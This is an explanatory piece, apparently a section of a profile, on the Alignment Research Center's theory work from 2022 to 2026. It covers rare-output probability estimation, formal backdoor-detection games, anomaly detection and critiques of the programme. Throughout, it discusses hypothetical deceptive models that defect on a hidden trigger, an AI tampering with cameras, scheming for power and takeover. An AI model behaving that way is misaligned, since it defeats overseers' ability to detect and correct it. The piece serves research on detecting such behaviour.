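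A deceptive model would probably mistake a test for a real opportunity occasionally. Catastrophes are complicated to bring about, so a benign model should cause one by accident far less often. A rough estimate could be enough to tell the two models apart, provided the detector C has some chance of recognising what the deceptive model does and rarely raises false alarms.

Suppose that M causes a catastrophe whenever some internal quantity is more than six standard deviations above its mean. If the quantity follows a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in a billion. A million random inputs will include no such case 99.9% of the time, so counting failures will almost always give an estimate of zero. But the same inputs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation quite precisely, and a normal curve with those values gives roughly the right probability.

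The fitted curve is wrong if the tail is not normal. Suppose one input in ten million contains a trigger that raises the quantity by ten standard deviations. The true probability is then about a hundred times higher than the estimate, yet nine times out of ten the million samples contain no trigger. A deceptive model could have just such a trigger, so ARC wanted to derive the distribution from the network's weights. Its simplest method treats M and C as one large network:

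1. Describe the inputs by a normal distribution with a given mean and covariance.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the first layer's outputs.
3. Assume that those outputs are normally distributed too.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the probability that the final output is 1.

This is the covariance method for arithmetic circuits applied to a network, and the third step can introduce huge errors. Many networks use the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If z is standard normal, ReLU(z) has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the probability that ReLU(z) exceeds 6 is still one in a billion. A normal distribution with the new mean and standard deviation puts that probability at about 4 × 10⁻²², which is too low by a factor of more than a trillion.

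A more flexible method describes each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently. If a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once and each is active on 1% of inputs, the estimated probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. However, the fitting procedure favours accuracy on typical inputs, so it may leave out a feature that matters only on rare ones.

ARC considered the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed. For example, suppose one layer computes h(x), a complicated function that equals 1 on half of all inputs, and passes on both h(x) and x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track how the first value was computed will treat them as two independent coin flips and estimate that they match half the time.

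Modelling all the layers together creates a different problem. A network might check that its activations are consistent, so the model of them must exclude combinations that no input could produce. But then it can only give exact probabilities for some real distribution of inputs. Suppose there is an even chance that either one of N inputs is catastrophic or none is, and no feasible calculation can settle which is true. The sensible estimate of the probability of catastrophe on a random input is 1/(2N), which such a model cannot reliably produce. ARC suspected that a better method would track summary statistics without requiring that a real distribution fit them all.

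Even a perfect estimate applies only to the chosen input distribution D. A deceptive model could misbehave only on an input that the red team cannot generate, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that may not be solved until later. Accurate estimation is also NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. ARC hoped to do well enough by building up the estimate alongside training, using the same information that shaped the model.

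### The first experiment

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters and random English words, and 256 target tokens for each. The true probabilities, found by taking many more samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always estimate the probability as zero.

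Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare event common. It corrects for this by weighting each input that triggers the event by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. In the six-standard-deviation case, one could sample from a normal distribution centred on 6. About half the samples would then exceed 6, each with a weight below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and dividing their combined weight by the total number of samples would give an estimate near one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the target more likely. One method chose each input token independently, while the other accounted for interactions between tokens.

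The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations. The first, simpler method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The second split each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them across samples, so n samples gave n² artificial examples.

The two kinds of importance sampling did best. The version that treats tokens independently did better on the smaller models, and the version that accounts for interactions did better on the larger ones. Recombining activations came third, and the fitted normal curve barely beat always guessing the same constant. The result counts against ARC's approach, since the method based on a presumption of independence did worse than methods that search for bad inputs. But ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a case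 where search must fail. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives its probability.

The experiment covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, a much simpler setting than a model carrying out a plan. Hilton (2025) still argued in *Low probability estimation* that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising, since a deceptive model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, was presented at a 2026 conference and addresses a related problem. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a model that answers billions of queries a day will occasionally produce harmful outputs even if each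 is very unlikely. ARC turned to much simpler networks with random weights, and by 2026 it had estimators that outperformed sampling on them.

### Detecting a planted trigger

A deceptive model resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which Xu co-wrote, examines when a defender can recognise the trigger. Earlier cryptographic work had shown that it may be infeasible to tell whether a model has a backdoor by inspecting the model alone. The paper therefore also gives the defender a specific input, and the defender must judge whether it is the trigger.

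In the paper's formal game, an attacker chooses a distribution D and a function f that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. The attacker next chooses a function f* that differs from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess, because nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one.

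For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here Θ allows for a constant factor, and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's outputs and takes a vote of their outputs on the given input. Small samples rarely include a point where f* differs from f, so the vote usually predicts what f would have returned. The proof gives the defender a probability of winning as close as desired to 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% when d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

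That defence can take exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, Christiano and colleagues proved three results:

- If an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently protect it. The reverse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a random function.
- Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits.
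- A defender can protect small decision trees on uniformly random inputs in the time it takes to evaluate one tree.

A decision tree examines one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf k steps down receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of random inputs. If f and f* send the trigger to leaves at depths j and k, they differ on at least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs. With ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, one of the two leaves must be at least 30 steps down. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the tree produces a single output, without running the tree on other inputs.

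Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, explained that ARC studied backdoors because standard training gives little assurance about the worst case. Hilton and Xu set out the analogy in the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The original function corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, the altered function to a deceptive model, the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model defects, and the attacker to training itself. If the two models disagreed often, training would remove the deception, so it is reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for the voting defence to succeed.

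The main weakness of the analogy is the random trigger. A deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning about its situation, so resampling may not avoid the trigger. Training new models to vote could also reproduce the deception, since training created it. A mechanistic defence could carry over better if it detected the computation the model uses to decide whether training is over, but the researchers had few examples of such defences. The negative result for circuits is also relevant, because trained networks are hard to read even when nobody has scrambled them. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process.

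### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. ARC then supported him in writing a series of posts on the obstacles and recommended the posts to its readers. He estimated that the full programme had about a 0% chance of success, and said that people at ARC usually estimated 10–20%.

He worried most about finding explanations. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains that further. But if an explanation may accept some regularities as brute facts, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which would hide what ARC wants to find. Trying to explain everything instead would be wasteful. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and a search for explanations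 could use up its resources working out that gravity explains both.

One ARC researcher replied in 2025 that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if these applications failed, but later agreed that any realistic use would have to deal with brute facts. ARC gave a fuller reply in 2026. It no longer treats facts about a model's own computation as brute, and accepts only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This gives ARC a principled way to decide which facts can go unexplained, but it had not yet tested the approach on a network trained on real data.

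Matolcsi also returned to the problem of harmless novelty in anomaly detection. If a robber attacks with tiny robots and the AI defends the diamond with its own, he saw no reason why a detector should classify this as normal and tampering as abnormal. ARC's best idea was that tampering is fragile. Undoing half of it makes the sensor readings inconsistent, whereas undoing half of an honest defence only loses the diamond. Matolcsi gave the counterexample of a robber who also attacks the cameras. Undoing half of the AI's defence would then leave some cameras hacked and others not, so an honest AI would appear to have tampered with them. ARC acknowledged the problem and had no solution. Matolcsi also thought that a scheming model might betray people for the same reason it had always acted, which was to gain power.

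Matolcsi was equally doubtful about estimating tail risk. He thought it was clearly impossible to estimate reliably how likely a chatbot, given ten random words, is to write at least a hundred words ending in a death threat, because so many unlikely routes lead to that result. ARC's usual answer was that an estimate only has to reflect what the model, or the process that trained it, "knows" about the risk. After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not say what that meant. He argued that if a model is explicitly planning a betrayal, extracting its own estimate of when the chance will come is the same problem as ELK.

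Anomaly detection has made the least progress since then. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC listed it as an optional part of the programme. He wrote that nobody had stated the hope for it as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for one. *MAD Agenda*, an undated personal page by another researcher, does propose some concrete conjectures. Winer said that he could not begin to explain how anomaly detection would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. ARC had mostly set it aside while trying to understand why models achieve a low loss at all.

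## Training theory researchers, and what the programme became, 2022 to 2026

Problems like anomaly detection need researchers who can make progress before anyone has stated the question precisely. Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, from August 2022, describes how he tried to do this. He credited most of the content to conversations with Christiano. Xu saw theory as much like experimental science, though he thought many people imagine someone sitting in a room until a brilliant idea arrives. The theorist forms hypotheses and tries to refute them, using thought experiments, toy examples and calculations as data.

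### Xu's method

Xu took the task of designing an algorithm and divided it into four kinds of work:

- deciding what should happen in realistic cases;
- turning those judgements into requirements for cases simple enough to work through by hand;
- proposing a general algorithm that meets the requirements;
- looking for cases where the algorithm does something unwanted.

Proposing and refuting algorithms is the same builder and breaker game. The other activities on the list are ways to get a precise idea of what success would look like. Xu usually switched between the four after a day or two, and said he would start to worry if he spent more than about three days on one alone.

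He recommended trying some naive algorithms early, in case the problem turns out to be easy. Most proposals in the 2021 ELK report were attempts of this kind. ARC thought one of them might work, and it learned from their failures what made the problem hard. After that, the theorist needs toy models, because it is too hard to tell what an algorithm would do in a realistic case.

One of Xu's toy models is a vault with two cameras. Let d mean that the diamond is present, and let h₁ and h₂ mean that someone has hacked the first or second camera. A camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

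x = d OR h₁

y = d OR h₂

A good direct translator would report d, that the diamond is present. Reporting "x AND y", that both cameras show a diamond, would be a mistake. Xu also asked whether the translator could acceptably report "d AND NOT h₁ AND NOT h₂", that the diamond is present and nobody has hacked anything.

| Situation | d | x AND y | d AND NOT h₁ AND NOT h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, no hacking | yes | yes | yes |
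| Diamond present, one camera hacked | yes | yes | no |
| Diamond gone, one camera hacked | no | no | no |
| Diamond gone, both cameras hacked | no | yes | no |

The stricter report never lists a missing diamond as safe, but it gives a false alarm in the second row. Whether the false alarm matters depends on what the owner wants from a translator. Xu wanted theorists to settle questions like this before designing anything.

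He then made the model harder. If a single hack h controls both cameras, x and y both equal d OR h. Swapping d and h leaves both equations unchanged, so no algorithm given only these equations can tell a diamond from a hack. When a toy problem turns out to be impossible, Xu advises going back to the realistic case and asking what structure the toy problem lacks. The anomaly detector he described to Filan a year later relied on sensors that fail separately, which excludes this case.

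Toy models can also expose contradictions between intuitions. Suppose f is a rule for what the theorist wants, and it seems natural that f(a AND b) = f(a) AND f(b). Since "a AND b" means the same as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", the theorist's rules for NOT and OR must give the same answer. If they don't, at least one of the rules is wrong.

Xu's most general advice was to be specific, and he didn't think real-world examples were always specific enough. "Pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" leaves too much unstated. He preferred something like strings of 1,000 bits, generated from the signs of jointly normal variables, where a "dog" is any string whose first 50 bits are all 1. He also urged theorists to push through tedious calculations, but to ask first what they hoped to learn. When several next steps looked reasonable, he thought theorists should usually explore them in parallel, and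 they should have concrete examples or algorithms to show within days or weeks.

A commenter objected that this advice would have kept Darwin off the *Beagle* and ruled out many of the experiments that Faraday did because they seemed interesting. Darwin also took about a year, with little visible progress, to get from how breeders select animals to the idea that nature could do the same. The commenter accepted that Xu was describing only one kind of research, but thought alignment's greatest shortage was of exploratory research.

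ARC's history partly supports this objection. Xu advised theorists to know what type of object they are searching for and which formal conditions it must meet, but in 2024 he and his colleagues were still looking for the right conditions on a heuristic estimator. His advice suits ARC's later work better because that work had a measurable target.

### Hiring and mentoring

In June 2023 the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Hilton, and up to three temporary ones. It advertised for more in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which Xu's author page lists as a joint post. ARC mainly wanted people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Applicants took a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, had a half-hour phone call and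 then spent a day at the office. ARC offered most people between $150,000 and $400,000 a year.

Recruits would work mostly alone on pieces of a larger problem and check in with an adviser perhaps twice a week. Some problems were pure mathematics, and others were loosely defined, such as how to find gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. Many would start with a visit of one to three months, after which ARC expected to offer about half of them a full-time job. ARC paused hiring in January 2024. By 2026 it was offering visiting positions year-round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team had joined that way.

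ARC also takes fellows through MATS, a ten-week fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. In summer 2022, its first full-scale run, MATS had 31 fellows and seven mentors from organisations including ARC. The organisers' call for applications, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, listed six mentors. Xu was not on that list or on those for the following winter and summer 2023.

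For 2026, MATS described ARC's stream as suited to fellows with a strong mathematical background and "mathematical maturity". Fellows work in ARC's Berkeley offices and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not unusual. They typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Most take on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. The ARC researchers with mentor profiles include Christiano and Wilson Wu, who previously worked on other approaches to interpretability. The description of the stream does not mention Xu.

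George Robinson leads a related stream in London. According to MATS, he is a former ARC researcher who now works independently and wants to build a research effort there around the same agenda. His fellows can look for ways to calculate quantities that people usually estimate by random sampling, find heuristic explanations for mathematical statements, or work on the theory of heuristic arguments itself. MATS asks that they know as much mathematics, physics or computer science as a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. Robinson lets fellows try a few problems first, but expects them to work almost entirely on one by the third week.

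Xu no longer works at ARC full-time. In May 2026 its team page listed him as an external research collaborator, and by September it no longer listed him. ARC's full-time researchers were then Christiano, Hilton, Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and Mike Winer. Xu has argued that safety researchers should work wherever one more person would reduce risk the most, and that too many may be concentrated in the same places.

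### Trying to beat sampling

The newer researchers work largely on the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that for any architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Performance is averaged over random instances of the architecture. Unlike the earlier conditions on heuristic estimators, this gives researchers a numerical benchmark. They choose a type of calculation, work out how accurate sampling would be with a given amount of computation, and look for a mechanistic method that is more accurate.

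ARC has no full definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A low loss on 100 random inputs therefore doesn't justify assuming a low average loss. The rule also covers a network's parts, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume they are correlated in general. Otherwise a deceptive model could fool the estimator through one of its components, even if nobody trusted the model's final output.

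In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer illustrated the difference with a problem from number theory. To calculate the function λ(i), count the prime factors of i, including repeats. An even count gives +1 and an odd count gives −1. The problem is to find the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 480 have an even number of factors and 520 an odd number. Sampling treats the rest as similar, so the estimate is

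(480 − 520)/1,000 = −0.04

A mechanistic estimator can start from the presumption that λ is equally often +1 and −1, and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. The 1,000 known values then add −40 to the total, and the unknown ones are expected to add nothing:

−40/2³⁰ ≈ −0.00000004

If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 above or below zero, so the mechanistic estimate is more than a thousand times closer. A mechanistic estimate can involve checking randomly chosen numbers, as long as it doesn't rely on the others resembling them. Winer pointed out that the presumption of independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. When such a presumption fails, ARC expects that someone could find an argument that explains the failure and corrects the estimate.

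ARC's best result by mid-2026 was an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function such as ReLU. The algorithm estimates a network's average output over normally distributed inputs from its weights. For a given accuracy, averaged over random weights, it needs less computation than Monte Carlo estimation, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results.

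A network with a single hidden layer shows where the advantage comes from. Let

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + vₙReLU(wₙ·x)

where each wᵢ is a list of weights and x is a list of independent standard normal inputs. Each wᵢ·x is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length of wᵢ, written ‖wᵢ‖. The average of ReLU(wᵢ·x) is therefore ‖wᵢ‖/√(2π), and the average output is exactly

(v₁‖w₁‖ + … + vₙ‖wₙ‖)/√(2π)

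This takes about as much computation as running the network once, whereas sampling takes 10,000 runs to get the typical error down to 1% of the output's standard deviation.

Deeper networks have no such simple formula, because the second layer's inputs are not exactly normal and depend on one another. ARC's algorithm applies cumulant propagation layer by layer. For most settings of the weights, the estimate gets more accurate as the algorithm tracks more cumulants.

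The Alignment Research Center also developed fairly general methods, competitive with sampling, for problems that involve the average of a random product. The proportion of possible inputs that satisfy a logical formula has this form, because it is the average of a product with one factor for each clause (1 if the input satisfies the clause and 0 if not). A clause that links three variables with "or" is true for 7/8 of inputs. For a formula with 100 such clauses, the presumption of independence gives

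(7/8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000016

Finding one satisfying input by sampling would take hundreds of thousands of tries. An estimate that treats the clauses as independent takes one line of arithmetic, but it needs corrections for variables that appear in more than one clause.

An ARC researcher who had first interned there in 2022 wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. Winer thought this kind of work was easy to divide, since academics in different fields could each take a type of calculation they already knew well. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit by an outside researcher he had invited. In 2026 ARC launched the public White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, and asked entrants to improve on ARC's algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons.

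### From random networks to trained ones

The principle concerns random weights, but training makes weights far from random. An estimator that works for typical networks could be badly wrong about a trained one, so it would also need information about the structure that training added. Winer's best guess was that this information should be a compressed description. For example, the AI AlphaZero learned board games only by playing against itself, so in principle the rules of the games, a short training program and a list of random numbers are enough to reproduce all its weights. But running that program takes enormous computation, so the estimator might also need longer descriptions that take less time to run.

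ARC hopes to collect such advice by watching training as it happens, because finished weights could be so scrambled that no efficient method could learn more from them than from the network's outputs. An observer who saw each piece of structure form would not have to unscramble it later. Winer admitted this part of the agenda was full of half-formed ideas and that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example. He said it would be a serious warning sign if ARC kept failing to find one.

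Real data raises another difficulty, because nobody can work out from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, so its mechanistic rule applies to the model but not to the source of the model's inputs. ARC treats them differently because training may have shaped the model's weights to fool people, and nothing has shaped the world's data in that way.

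This division can also make samples more useful. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and the model fails whenever an input exceeds 3. The model fails 0.135% of the time. Counting the failures among T samples gives an estimate of this rate with an average squared error of about 0.00135/T. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating how much of the normal curve lies above 3, gives an error of about 0.00002/T, nearly 70 times smaller. The gain depends on the inputs being normal. ARC had spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem, though Winer thought it had recently become a series of well-defined technical questions.

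### Christiano's return and his two bets

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, after working for the US government on AI safety. He explained the decision in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Those methods could all fail together, for example if very capable models end up pursuing reward however developers arrange the training. He considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

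Most developers who want a model to behave well in new situations adjust its training and hope that the good behaviour carries over. ARC wants to predict from the model's internals what it would do in situations that nobody can stage in a laboratory, and then train directly against that prediction. Christiano thought this depended on two bets:

- Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as in Gowers's no-coincidence principle. Christiano thought this very likely.
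- Finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gave this less than even odds. People have discovered patterns by hand and explained them by hand, so he hoped that gradient descent could explain what gradient descent had found.

Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real data, and to use them to answer questions that sampling cannot. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that ARC's next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. These are personal judgements, and the 10% is far above Matolcsi's estimate. Even on Christiano's figures, ARC will probably fall short of these goals, so the case for its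 work depends on how valuable success would be.

In the discussion of the post, a critic argued that most so-called alignment work consists of designing training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique in use has a real chance of working for much more capable systems. A respondent from ARC's side replied that such work does count as an existing method and that developers could push it much further. This reply also weakens the case for ARC, because if existing methods could work in principle but developers apply them badly, a new theory is not the most urgent need. The respondent acknowledged this as one of the main arguments against joining a project like ARC.

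Someone else asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. ARC does not expect people to understand the explanation by reading it, but the explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computing than playing the games. If the program stopped trying to win, the estimated chance of winning would fall, though the explanation would never show that the program had stopped trying. Similarly, when a model begins a takeover, the estimated chance that an investigation would uncover something terrible should rise sharply. This fails if no investigation would reveal the takeover, which is close to the original problem of the hacked cameras.

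Christiano thought that if ARC's bet was going to fail, there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months. An early test is AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks. One of them has 432 weights and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with about 95% accuracy. A commenter reported deriving that accuracy exactly from the weights, but has kept the code private. ARC said it could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. It is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster with model size than those of training.
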